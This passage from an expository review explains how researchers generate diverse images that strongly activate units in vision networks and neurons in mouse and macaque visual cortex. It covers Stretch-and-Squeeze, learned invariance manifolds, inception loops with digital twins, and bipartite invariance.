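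An invariance path shows only one image at each distance, and the angle between two images depends on their pixels alone. Later work removed both restrictions.

### Ranking images on two goals

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani and colleagues measure the distance in any layer they choose. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, has two goals:

$$\text{maximize } \lVert y_k(x) - y_k(x_{\text{ref}}) \rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{minimize } \lvert a(x) - a(x_{\text{ref}}) \rvert .$$

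Here $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference image, $y_k(x)$ denotes the activations of layer $k$ for the image $x$ (or its pixels, if $k=0$), and $a$ is the activation of the target unit. The first goal is to move the image away from the reference, and the second is to keep the unit's response at its original level. The reference is usually the unit's MEI but can be a photograph.

The program adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers rather than the pixels themselves. An image generator, a separate network trained on natural images, turns the code into a picture. In each round, an evolutionary optimizer called CMA-ES draws 50 codes at random from a probability distribution. The program generates the 50 images, shows them to the network and ranks them. The optimizer then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the codes of the best 15. The procedure requires only the network's responses and no gradients,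 so in principle it would also work on a living neuron.

Each image has two scores, and adding them together to rank the images would require a weight, like the one Cadena and colleagues had to choose separately for every unit. Tausani and colleagues rank the images by Pareto fronts instead. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The first front contains every image that no other image dominates. Removing those images and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on.

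Suppose image A is at a distance of 100 from the reference and loses 5 percent of the activation. Image B is at 200 and loses 20 percent, C is at 90 and loses 10 percent, and D is at 150 and loses 30 percent. A dominates C, and B dominates D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B is farther away but A loses less activation. The first front is therefore A and B, and the second is C and D. The program sorts the images within each front by change in activation, smallest first, which gives the order A, B, C, D.

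This tie-break acts partly like a weight, favoring activation over distance. Tausani and colleagues chose it because the search had trouble reaching the target activation while increasing the distance. A run ends after 500 rounds, or earlier if 90 percent of the current images activate the unit at least as strongly as the best of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Each run contributes one image, so a set of ten requires ten runs with different random seeds.

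### How far the images go

The main test used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small changes designed to fool it, until such changes no longer work well. Tausani and colleagues ran the search ten times per unit, using the MEI as the reference and measuring distance in pixels.

The resulting images lay at a mean distance of 271 from the MEI. The images had 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance, between a black image and a white one, is

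$$\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 388.$$

Two photographs from the same ImageNet class are about 143 apart on average, so the search went almost twice that far.

The stretched images activated the unit 34 percent less than the MEI on average, which would put them below the 90 percent minimum that Cadena and colleagues used. But the MEI is a demanding standard, because an optimized image can activate an output unit far more than photographs do. Most of the stretched images produced activations that would rank in the top 0.1 percent of responses to natural images.

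Tausani and colleagues also rotated, shifted and rescaled the MEIs. The stretched images had a greater pixel distance from the MEI than any of these changes could produce, and they preserved much more of the activation than the most extreme versions did. The team concluded that the method finds the changes a unit has learned to tolerate, and that tests with preset changes can miss them. The result supports the second conclusion. But most of the stretched images differed from the MEI in brightness and contrast, which efficiently increases pixel distance. A fairer comparison would have included simple brightness and contrast adjustments of the MEI, which may also produce large pixel distances with little loss of activation.

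Both goals were necessary. When the program only preserved activation, the images ended up no farther from the MEI than the random images it started with. When it only maximized distance, the unit's activation stayed near its low starting value. Reversing the two goals produced images that stayed close to the MEI but silenced the unit. Their mean distance from the MEI was 72, and they lowered the activation by 111 percent, which is possible because an output unit's activation can be negative.

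The method also helps show which part of an image a hidden unit responds to. Changing any pixel can increase the distance from the starting image, so the search will tend to alter whatever the unit's activation doesn't depend on. Tausani and colleagues tested 50 units in a middle layer and 50 in a late layer and judged that the stretched images isolated the important region more clearly than the MEIs. A stretched image may also contain unrelated additions, because they increase the distance, but these should vary between random seeds.

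### The layer in which distance is measured

Tausani and colleagues repeated the search for the same 77 output units, measuring distance once in a middle layer and once in a late layer. Increasing the distance between pixels had mainly changed brightness and contrast, and sometimes size. Increasing it in the middle layer changed texture and color, and in the late layer it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects, so the "cup" unit, for instance, could yield several cups.

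A distance measured in a layer reflects only the differences that change that layer's activations. Suppose that darkening a picture of a cup moves it by 200 in pixels but by only 5 in the late layer, where brightness has little effect. Turning the cup moves the picture by 100 in pixels and by 300 in the late layer. If both changes affect the unit's activation equally, a search that measures distance in pixels will darken the cup, and a search that measures it in the late layer will turn the cup. Because the same unit gives different results, a statement about how invariant it is means little without specifying the layer used to measure distance.

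The labels "texture" and "pose" come from looking at the images, and Tausani and colleagues call them approximate. To check that the three sets differ, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the pixels which layer had produced an image. Given a few dozen numbers per image, it was right more than 80 percent of the time for the adversarially trained network and almost always for a standard one. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. These results confirm that the sets differ, but don't show that the labels describe the differences correctly.

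The method's advantage in variety over restarts and random photographs also depends on the layer. With middle-layer stretching, it held in both networks. With late-layer stretching, it held fully only in the adversarially trained network, because the standard network's images were less varied than random photographs. Pixel stretching produced the least varied sets, so the advantage over restarts is clearest when distance is measured inside the network.

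For one output unit, "chickadee", Tausani and colleagues made 500 images per layer and estimated how many independent ways the images varied. PCA needed 230 to 340 directions to account for 95 percent of the variation. A second estimate, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbors, gave only 10 to 30 dimensions. The two estimates can disagree when the set of images is curved, just as a curled sheet of paper extends in three directions but is two-dimensional. Both estimates were highest for the middle layer and lowest for the pixels. The numbers are rough because they come from a single unit and the search favors distant images over those in between. Even so, if the true figure is anywhere near 10, six or ten images can only sample such a unit's invariances.

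The program can measure distance in a layer using only a small sample of its activations. The middle layer has 200,704 activations, and a random sample of 100 gave images with kinds of change similar to those from the full layer. This is useful for neuroscience, where an electrode array reaches only a small fraction of the cells in an area.

### Recognizing the stretched images

Tausani and colleagues tested whether people see a unit's class in the images that activate it, such as a cup in an image that activates the "cup" unit. They recruited 25 people online. They took photographs from 12 ImageNet classes as references and stretched each one in pixels, in the middle layer and in the late layer, using both the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a standard one. Participants saw each image for a twentieth of a second, followed by a flash of noise, and then picked one of 12 class names.

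People recognized images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the search stretched the pixels and got worse with each deeper layer. But for the standard network, images from late-layer stretching were easier to recognize than the other two kinds, which did not differ significantly.

Participants recognized the adversarially trained network's MEIs about as well as photographs, but recognized the standard network's MEIs poorly. Testing only MEIs would have overstated the adversarially trained network's agreement with people, because the stretched images show that this agreement weakens as the units' tolerances become more abstract.

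Tausani and colleagues gave the same test to other networks and also compared their images with metamers. A metamer is an image that a program has changed until its activations in a chosen layer match those of a reference photograph. It therefore stays close to the reference in that layer, while a stretched image moves far away. Six adversarially trained networks, whose answers closely followed those of the human participants, recognized the following shares of the images:

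| Source of the images | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network, stretched | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |
| Standard network, stretched | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained network, metamers | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Standard network, metamers | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |

Images that lay farther from the reference were not consistently harder to recognize. Relative to the average distance between two photographs of the same class, the adversarially trained network's images were 2.0 times as far from the reference in pixels, 1.8 times in the middle layer and 1.7 times in the late layer. People found these images harder to recognize from pixels to the late layer, even though the relative distance fell. The standard network's late-layer images had the largest relative distance of any set, at 2.2 times, and were the easiest of that network's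 images to recognize.

Incomplete searches may explain part of the standard network's trend. In the earlier runs, which used MEIs as references, 87 percent of the searches that stretched this network's pixels reached the 500-round limit without meeting the activation target, compared with 6 percent for the late layer. Some of the network's unrecognizable images may therefore be weaker stimuli. This cannot explain the adversarially trained network's trend, because its searches also met the target more often in deeper layers while recognition declined.

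The decline also does not apply to every form of adversarial training. The network in the main test was trained against changes whose total size across the image was limited. Tausani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained against changes limited at each pixel separately. Other networks trained this way recognized its images equally well or better when the stretching was deeper. No people took part in that test.

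Vision transformers gave another pattern. They cut an image into patches that all exchange information from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional layer combines only nearby positions. Tausani and colleagues tested one transformer trained on ImageNet and one from CLIP, again with networks as the observers. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and gave images that were hard to recognize. Stretching the middle or late layer gave more recognizable images, but the images from the two layers looked alike. Tausani and colleagues relate this to the view that transformers process images less strictly in stages than convolutional networks do.

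### What the generator contributes

Whether people recognize a stretched image depends partly on the generator, which learned from natural images and so tends to produce naturalistic pictures. Ordinary MEIs of standard networks usually contain fine, noisy patterns. The stretched images of the standard ResNet-50 did not, which Tausani and colleagues attribute to the generator. The absence of these patterns doesn't show that the network is unaffected by them, because the search was unlikely to produce them.

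The generator also complicates the comparison with metamers. In the late layer of the standard network, the adversarially trained observers recognized 64 percent of the stretched images and 12 percent of the metamers. This gap could come from the two methods' different goals, or from the generator, because the metamers were made by a gradient-based program that did not use it. Making late-layer metamers with the generator could separate the two causes. Tausani and colleagues ran a similar search but measured distance only in pixels.

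Comparisons between networks are safer to interpret than absolute recognition rates, because the same generator made the images for both networks. The generator can make every image more natural, but that alone can't explain why the two networks show opposite trends. A different generator might raise or lower all the recognition rates.

Tausani and colleagues chose a generator from 2016 over newer, more realistic ones because they were concerned that a strong generator would add photorealistic detail that units in early and middle layers are unlikely to encode. A very good generator might draw a complete, well-lit cup even if the unit only responded to the curve of its handle. A weaker generator adds less detail of its own, but every generator has images it can't produce, and the search can't find invariances that involve those images.

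### Whether the images form one connected set

Stretch-and-Squeeze does not test whether the reference can be changed gradually into any other image in the set without the response falling much along the way, though the term "invariance manifold" suggests that it can. Its search for invariances starts from random codes and uses the reference only as something to move away from, so the final image may lie on a different peak of the response.

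Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, compared searches from both starting points, using the same type of generator and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They first found a peak image $I^{*}$ for each unit. They then looked for images at a chosen activation level $c$ by minimizing

$$\lvert a(x) - c \rvert + \beta\, D(x, I^{*}),$$

where $D$ measures how different two images look, and a negative $\beta$ rewards distance. A local search started from the peak, and a global search started from a random code. If all the images at that level formed one connected set, both searches should be able to get equally far from the peak.

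Across 60 units in each of six layers, the global searches got farther on average than the local ones. They got about 1.5 and 1.6 times as far in two middle layers, and the ratio was larger in later layers. Wang and Ponce concluded that images that produce equal responses in a unit generally do not form one connected set. They picture the peaks of middle-layer units as joined by ridges, and those of late-layer units as more isolated.

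The conclusion rests on the openly stated assumption that a search can reach every point of a connected set. A local search that stalled on a winding ridge would produce the same ratio. The result also applies only to images the generator can make. Two peaks that look separate among those images might be connected through images it can't make.

Wang and Ponce also measured the shape of individual peaks by comparing the distances from the peak to the farthest and nearest images at the same activation level. In the second-to-last layer, the farthest image was on average only 1.8 times as far away as the nearest, so the response fell at a similar rate in every direction. In middle layers the ratio was much larger, so the response fell much more slowly in some directions than in others.

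A search that starts at the peak should therefore work best for middle-layer units, which have long flat directions. For late-layer units it may find little variety, while searches from random starts may find more. But the images from random starts may be separate facets instead of parts of one continuous invariance. The changes of pose and number that Tausani and colleagues found for output units could be either. Generating the images between two codes and measuring the unit's activation for each would help distinguish the two, although a dip in activation on one path wouldn't rule out another path without one.

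### Learning a continuous map

One can train a small network to produce the whole range of images instead of collecting them separately. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues did this for models of neurons in the visual cortex in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (2022). Their network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness, so running it for every pixel produces an image. They added another input, $z$, which is the same for every pixel in an image. Varying $z$ gradually changes the image smoothly.

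They trained a new network for each neuron, using a fixed model that predicts the neuron's response. The objective, in the slightly later notation of Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, is to maximize the average over many values $z_i$ of

$$\frac{a(z_i)}{a_{\text{MEI}}} + \lambda \log \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\,j \text{ near } i}\; e^{\,s_{ij}/\tau}}{\operatorname{mean}_{\,k \text{ far from } i}\; e^{\,s_{ik}/\tau}} .$$

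The first term is the neuron's response to the picture at $z_i$ divided by its response to the MEI. In the second term, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the pictures at $z_i$ and $z_j$. The fraction is large if nearby values of $z$ give similar pictures and distant values give different ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the second term distinguishes degrees of similarity, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

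The researcher has to choose whether the parameter that varies the image runs along a line with two ends or around a circle, where the last setting leads back to the first. For a model complex cell, Baroni and colleagues found that a circle covered all the phases, while a line covered only half of them. Two Gabor patches whose phases differ by $\varphi$ have a cosine similarity of about $\cos\varphi$, which is lowest at 180 degrees. Because the ends of the line are far apart, the objective rewards making their images as different as possible, which puts them at opposite phases. Extending the range further would make the two images more alike again.

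With two adjustable inputs, the network could separate two invariances. For a model neuron that responds to any phase and orientation, one input came to control phase and the other orientation. At a high temperature, however, the network learned the phases but not the orientations. For a simple cell, which has no invariance, every setting of the inputs produced the same image.

Unlike a handful of images, a continuous map includes the images in between and puts them in order, so a researcher can see how one changes into the next. Simply blending two images may not produce the ones in between, since two Gabor patches of opposite phase cancel out. But a smooth-looking map doesn't prove that the invariance is continuous. Baroni and colleagues found that their network could also approximate sets with gaps, sometimes by jumping from one picture to another. Plotting the response along the map is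 a useful check, because a dip would suggest that the map is crossing a gap.

Bashiri and colleagues used the maps to compare neurons. Two complex cells may perform the same function at different positions, orientations and sizes, so their images can look quite different. Because the generating network computes each image from coordinates, transforming the coordinates shifts, rotates, rescales or slants the entire set. Bashiri and colleagues learned one neuron's map, then searched for the transformation that made its images activate a second neuron most strongly. A high average response means that the second neuron responds to the full range of images that the first one does, once they are transformed.

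The reverse need not be true. The single patch for a simple cell will strongly activate a complex cell if it is moved suitably, but many of the complex cell's patches will activate the simple cell only weakly or not at all. The comparison therefore shows whether two neurons are similar and which is more tolerant.

Grouping 36 simulated neurons by these responses correctly recovered their six types. Bashiri and colleagues then applied the method to a model of neurons recorded from the primary visual cortex of two macaques, using the 100 neurons that the model predicted best. They found five groups, the two largest of which corresponded to simple and complex cells. One of the smaller groups responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes in them.

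All five groups included neurons from both animals. Bashiri and colleagues also showed the images to a second model with a different design, and the images produced on average 89 percent of the response to that model's own images. This makes it less likely that the invariances are quirks of one model. The number of groups is less certain, because the researchers set the cutoff after looking at the images and could not rule out that recording errors had created some groups.

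Baroni and colleagues used a single dial for every neuron, which seemed sufficient for these cells. For two dials, they trained on a grid of 20 settings each, or 400 pictures at every step. An output unit of an image classifier would be much harder to map if its invariances have 10 or more dimensions. The same grid with ten dials would contain about 10 trillion pictures, so mapping such a unit would require sampling the settings instead of covering them all.

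## Testing diverse image sets on neurons in the visual cortex

Bashiri and colleagues used a model to map the invariances of monkey neurons, but did not show the resulting images to the monkeys. Such a test would be unnecessary for an artificial unit, because the search runs on the unit itself. For a neuron, the search runs on a model, and the images may only exploit the model's quirks. If they do, the neuron will respond weakly to them, so testing them on the neuron can expose a mistake that would go unnoticed in the model.

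Researchers search for images using a model of the neurons because an animal can't look at enough pictures. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, a functional digital twin, as a deep network that learns how recorded neurons respond to images. It can then predict responses to images the animal has never seen. One of the searches described below takes 3,000 steps for a set of 20 images. Showing a mouse every intermediate image once, at about 0.9 seconds each, would take 15 hours for one neuron, and the recording still wouldn't provide a gradient.

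### A model of monkey V1

In 2018, Cadena and colleagues applied their smallest-distance objective to a three-layer convolutional network that predicted how neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys respond to photographs. They found only the two familiar types of cell, simple and complex. Older methods can find both types, but this method could also have revealed an invariance that nobody had thought to test for. Since none appeared, they concluded that V1 neurons probably have no other major invariances.

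That conclusion depends heavily on the model, which can only show an invariance it has learned from the recordings. Bashiri and colleagues later used a newer model of monkey V1 and found that three of their five groups of neurons fitted neither type. The 2018 conclusion was therefore probably too strong, although Bashiri and colleagues point out that confirming the extra groups would take an experiment in the animal.

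### The inception loop

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) introduced a procedure for generating images with a model and then testing them in the animal. On the first day, a mouse looks at thousands of photographs while a microscope records the activity of thousands of V1 neurons. Overnight, the researchers train a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to a photograph, then use activation maximization on the network to make a most exciting input (MEI) for each chosen neuron. Over the following days, they show these images to the same mouse and record the same neurons again.

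The network has three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons, followed by a separate output for each neuron. Two other parts correct for factors the researchers can measure but not control. One uses pupil position to estimate where the mouse is looking. The other uses pupil size and running speed to adjust for the mouse's state, since a neuron's response to the same image changes with both.

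In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their MEI than to the best Gabor patch, and the difference was statistically significant for 93 of them. Many of the MEIs contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, which the standard models of simple and complex cells would not have predicted.

Walker and colleagues also restarted the optimization from different random images and got much the same MEI each time. They concluded that "there are not many obvious invariances in the selected V1 cells". Restarts are weak evidence for that, as the pooled complex cell showed. The team was also less likely to find invariances because it kept only neurons whose responses a linear filter with a threshold predicted reasonably well. A perfectly phase-invariant cell would fail this test, since it responds equally to a striped patch and to the same patch with light and dark swapped.

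### Making the varied exciting inputs

Ding and colleagues used the inception loop to look for invariances directly. They showed each mouse 5,000 photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times. They used the repeats to measure how much a neuron's response varies when the image stays the same, because this variation limits how well any model can predict the response. With a correction for this limit, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice. Each prediction was the average from four networks trained from different random starting weights.

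For each neuron they selected, they made 20 images called varied exciting inputs. (An earlier version of the work, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, calls them diverse exciting inputs.) The search minimizes

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\Bigl(0.85-\frac{a(x_i)}{a_{\text{MEI}}},\;0\Bigr)\;-\;\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j),$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the predicted response to image $x_i$, $a_{\text{MEI}}$ is the predicted response to the MEI, and $d$ is the distance between two images. The second term is the diversity term of Cadena and colleagues, with the sign reversed because the search now minimizes. The first term enforces an activation floor of 85 percent. An image at 80 percent of the MEI's response adds 0.05 to the sum, while an image at 85 or 95 percent adds nothing.

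Unlike the 2018 objective, this one doesn't reward activation above the floor. If an image is at 95 percent, the search can lower its activation to increase distance without penalty. Many of the images should therefore end up close to the floor, so 85 percent is the natural figure to compare with measurements in the animal.

Ding and colleagues started the search from 20 copies of the neuron's most exciting input (MEI), each with different random noise added. They measured the distance between images by comparing pixels within the neuron's receptive field, and kept mean brightness and contrast fixed. They chose $\lambda$ in the same way as Cadena and colleagues, but required every image to reach the minimum activation.

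To check the procedure, they simulated 60 simple and 60 complex cells, generated noisy responses to 5,000 photographs, and fitted the same type of network to those responses. The image sets showed a single phase for the simple cells and many phases for the complex cells. The procedure can therefore reveal an invariance despite noisy data and an imperfect model, at least when the invariance is as simple as phase invariance.

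They summarized each set with a diversity index, based on the average distance between its images. They scaled it so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1:

$$D = \frac{\bar d - \bar d_{\text{simple}}}{\bar d_{\text{complex}} - \bar d_{\text{simple}}}.$$

The mouse neurons form a continuum on this scale. Some yielded 20 nearly identical images, and a few yielded the same stripes at different phases. For others, all the images looked like crops of a single texture, much as they did for the texture detectors in VGG-19. Many neurons showed a new pattern, in which one part of the image stayed the same across the set while another part varied.

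### Responses in the mice

The team then showed the images to the mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the average response to the 20 varied images was 75 percent of the response to the MEI, below the 85 percent minimum set in the model. The shortfall is statistically clear across the population, but the neurons still responded strongly to images that the search had made as different as possible.

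An average over 20 images could hide some that drive the neuron weakly. If ten images drove the neuron as well as the MEI and the other ten only half as well, the average would also be 75 percent. In two other mice, Ding and colleagues therefore chose ten images at random for each of 149 neurons and showed each image 20 times. The average response was 74 percent of the MEI's, and 274 of the 1,490 images (18 percent) gave a response significantly below 85 percent of the MEI's.

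Some of the other 82 percent may also have fallen short of the floor, since neurons are noisy and 20 presentations can easily miss a moderate shortfall. The team estimated how often their test would detect shortfalls of different sizes. The observed rate suggested that individual images typically produced between 64 and 73 percent of the MEI's response, which is below the prediction but still strong.

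With any imperfect model, neurons are likely to respond somewhat less strongly than predicted, because the search keeps images with high predicted responses, including some whose responses the model overestimates. These errors become more likely as the search for variety moves images further from the MEI.

Ding and colleagues compared the varied images with two control sets, one made by changing the MEI in random directions and the other by finding patches of natural photographs that resembled it. All the control images were closer to the MEI in pixel space than any of the varied images. Yet the random changes produced only 55 percent of the response to the varied images, and the natural patches 63 percent. Since the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the MEI, the controls produced roughly 40 and 50 percent of it. The neurons therefore tolerate particular large changes to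 the MEI but not all smaller ones, and the model had correctly identified many of the large changes they tolerate.

The apparent invariance might also arise only because the varied images look alike to a mouse, whose vision is much less sharp than ours. To test this, the team trained a simple classifier to identify which of two varied images the mouse was seeing, using the activity of the whole recorded population. Its median accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The differences between the images therefore do reach V1, even though the target neuron responds strongly to both.

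### Bipartite invariance

Ding and colleagues call the new pattern bipartite invariance. One part of the neuron's receptive field, the fixed subfield, needs a specific pattern in a specific place. The other part, the variable subfield, needs a particular texture but responds to almost any piece of it. In the terms Cadena and colleagues used for VGG-19, the neuron behaves like a texture detector in only part of its receptive field.

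Looking at 20 images is not enough to establish this, so the team turned the description into a recipe for new images:

$$x = m_V\,T + m_F\,x_{\text{MEI}}.$$

The masks $m_V$ and $m_F$ select the variable and fixed subfields, $T$ is a random piece of a larger texture, and $x_{\text{MEI}}$ is the MEI. To find the subfields, the team measured how much each pixel varied across the 20 images and assigned the most variable pixels to $m_V$. They optimized the larger texture so that random pieces of it, combined with the fixed part of the MEI, would activate the model neuron strongly. They repeated this for several sizes of the variable subfield and kept the size that best combined a strong response with variety.

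For comparison, they also made images in which the texture filled the whole receptive field. Cadena and colleagues optimized the same kind of texture for their shift-invariance index, and it should strongly activate a neuron that tolerates shifts everywhere in its receptive field.

In the mice, the two-part images evoked 86 percent of the response to the original varied images, while the whole-field textures evoked only 31 percent. The textures evoked weaker responses than even randomly changed versions of the MEI, which still contained much of the original pattern. Most of the tested neurons therefore can't be texture detectors across their whole receptive field.

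The two-part images have an advantage, however, because they contain a piece of the MEI. If the variable subfield were tiny, they would be almost copies of the MEI and would work for any neuron. Ding and colleagues excluded the neurons whose two-part images were mostly fixed and still found strong responses. When they removed each part from the MEI separately, the response fell to 74 percent without the fixed part and 33 percent without the variable part. Some of the removed part remained visible at the border, so these figures probably understate how much each part contributes.

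The response also depends on the specific content of both parts. When the team replaced the fixed part of the two-part images with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55 percent, and when they used another neuron's texture in the variable part, it fell to 74 percent. A neuron thus responds more strongly to many pieces of its own texture than to a different texture, but its response to the different texture is still substantial.

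If the microscope mixed the signals of two neighboring neurons, one simple and one complex, the combined "neuron" might seem to have a fixed part and a variable part. To check for this error, the team also recorded from mouse V1 with electrodes and found similar levels of diversity and bipartite invariance. Neither measure depended on how much a recording showed signs of mixing. Eye movements could also make a neuron seem to tolerate shifts in a pattern, but models trained on trials with large and small eye movements gave similar results.

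Ding and colleagues tried two other descriptions. One allowed both subfields to vary, each with its own texture, and the other blended the MEI and a texture across the whole receptive field. Both produced images that resembled the original sets less and activated the neurons less. The two-part description is therefore better than these alternatives, although they acknowledge that a strict division into fixed and variable parts is a simplification that ignores interactions between them.

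In about three quarters of the neurons, the variable subfield responded best to finer detail than the fixed subfield did. Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to detect the edges of objects, where fine texture often meets a smoother background. To explore this, they took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. For 99 percent of the model neurons, the best of these images contained a boundary between two kinds of stripe. The high figure is less surprising because three of the four types of image in the collection had such boundaries, but most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single set of stripes.

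Ding and colleagues compare the neurons to high-low frequency detectors, units in artificial networks that respond to fine patterns on one side of the receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. The team tested the two-part images in the mice, but the link to object edges rests on the model's predictions, so it has less support.

### Changing how the images are made

If the invariance belongs to the neuron, the images shouldn't depend much on the method. For 97 neurons from eight mice, Ding and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

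- They started from random noise instead of the MEI.
- They retrained the four networks from new random weights, or used only one of them.
- They compared images by the predicted responses of the whole population instead of by pixels.
- They replaced the search with the continuous map of Baroni and colleagues.
- They used a network with a different architecture.

In every case, the new images for a neuron were about as diverse as its original set, and they resembled that set more than they resembled other neurons' sets. A search that starts from the MEI could miss images on a separate peak, but the result for noise suggests that it missed little here.

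The result for the distance measure can be reconciled with *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, where the same unit gave very different images depending on the layer in which the team measured distance. The pixel-based search in that study mostly changed brightness and contrast, which Ding and colleagues kept fixed. Their test was also easier to pass, because images for the same neuron can differ noticeably and still resemble each other more than they resemble images for a random neuron.

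All of these comparisons were made on models trained on the same kind of recordings. Tausani and colleagues write that such methods are "only as good as the fidelity of the digital twin". *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared eight digital twins of mouse V1 that differed in architecture but had the same data and training objective. Twins with similar accuracy did not always have similar internal representations, and the study raises the possibility that two equally accurate twins fail on different kinds of image. Accuracy on photographs therefore does not guarantee accuracy on synthetic images, which can look quite unlike the training photographs.

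Ding and colleagues ran a harder test in three more mice. They trained one model directly on responses to photographs. They trained a second on predicted responses to photographs, which came from a twin trained on responses to movies. The varied images from the second model produced 80 percent of the MEI's response in the mice, slightly more than in the main experiment. But the diversity indices from the two models had a correlation of only 0.46. Both models can produce varied images that strongly activate a neuron, yet they often give different estimates of how diverse its images are compared with those of other neurons. The index is therefore more reliable for describing a population than for ranking individual neurons.

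The team needed the movie-based method to study MICrONS, a dataset from one mouse that combines recordings of neurons watching movies with an electron-microscope map of their connections. Neurons receiving a connection tended to have a higher diversity index than the neurons sending it. The average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose branches came close without connecting. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that neurons build invariance by pooling input from less invariant ones, but the difference is small and comes from only 19 sending neurons.

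### How rare strong natural images are

Ding and colleagues screened 41 million natural image crops, cutting them to the shape of the receptive field and matching their brightness and contrast to the MEI's to improve their chances. Even so, only 0.006 percent reached 85 percent of the MEI's predicted response. Only 0.17 percent reached 64 percent, the lower end of what individual varied images achieved in the mice.

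If the first figure is an average over neurons, it amounts to about 2,500 crops per neuron. But most neurons had 20 or fewer, so a minority must account for nearly all of the strong crops.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on dataset examples alone. At a rate of 0.006 percent, a collection of 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet validation set, would contain about three that reach the 85 percent floor. The top nine would be mostly weaker stimuli, and for the typical neuron they might include no strong ones. Walker and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a smaller set of 5,000 natural images, of which an average of 0.04 percent, or two images, exceeded 75 percent of the response to the MEI.

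Natural images still help show what a neuron responds to most. Walker and colleagues found that the best patch among just 5,000 photographs often looked strikingly like the MEI. In the later study, the crops that strongly activated a neuron also resembled the synthetic images, but they varied less, even when Ding and colleagues picked the 20 that differed most from one another. Dataset examples can therefore show the right feature but understate how much it can vary.

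Other neurons may be less selective. Karantzas and colleagues used digital twins to predict how neurons in two visual areas of macaques, V1 and the later area V4, respond to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons responded strongly to only a few images, but many responded in a graded way to most of them. For neurons with graded responses, a large photograph collection may show the range much better. The two studies used different measures, so we can't compare their percentages directly.

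Many of those graded neurons were also active without any image and became less active when particular features appeared. Images that excite a neuron don't show this suppression, so describing such a neuron also requires images that suppress it. Karantzas and colleagues made these by optimizing images to minimize the neurons' responses.

### Which neurons these results cover

The main tests favored neurons with high diversity. In nine of the 14 mice, Ding and colleagues chose at random from neurons whose images were more diverse than the size of their receptive fields would predict. In the other five, they chose from all the neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well, about 79 percent of those they considered, and found similar results. Bipartite invariance is therefore unlikely to be limited to a few unusual cells, but the team did not test neurons that responded unreliably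 or that the model predicted poorly. They also had to find the same cells again on the second day, and only 56 percent of the chosen neurons per session passed all the matching checks.

Mouse V1 is an early visual area, and the 85 percent floor may not suit later ones. In the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, which is important for recognizing objects, a neuron's response often changes when an object moves or changes size, but the neuron tends to keep responding more to the same objects than to others. Ding and colleagues note that a different definition of invariance may be necessary there, because a fixed floor would count such a neuron as intolerant of these changes.

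Researchers can also skip the model and guide the search with a neuron's own firing. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026), did this in macaques with two image generators, one that tends to produce textures and another that produces realistic objects. After each round of images, an evolutionary search used the measured firing rates to choose the next round. For one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the search produced a curved brown surface with the texture generator and a birdlike animal on grass with the object generator. The site responded about equally to both.

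This avoids errors in a model of the neuron, but the generator still limits what the search can find. In V1, all ten searches with the texture generator raised the firing rate, while all ten with the object generator failed to. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 searches. The method also has no term that rewards variety and produces only one optimized kind of image per generator, so it can't yet show the range of images that a digital twin can.

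## Telling unrelated features from variation within one feature

The inferotemporal site that responded equally to a curved brown surface and to a birdlike animal on grass may respond to a detail the two pictures share, or to two unrelated features. The same ambiguity arises for any unit whose image set is varied, and looking at the images rarely resolves it.

### A channel for cats, foxes and cars

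The best-known example is channel 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e, which *Feature Visualization* calls unit 55. Its diverse batch contained cats, foxes and cars. The cats and foxes could be variation within one feature, since their faces are much alike, but the car bodies don't fit that feature. Three years later, Olah and colleagues used the same channel as their example of a polysemantic unit.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" rules out the possibility that the unit responds to a subtle feature shared by cats and cars. Such a feature might be a pair of bright spots side by side, which could be either eyes or headlights. The cat legs and whiskers in the optimized images count against this, because they would not help activate a detector of paired spots.

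Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded from examples like this one that units "are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets", and suggested studying combinations of units instead. If we treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit, each unit is a direction in that space, and so is any weighted mixture of units. The team found that randomly chosen directions seemed interpretable less often than single units did, and in 2017 they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

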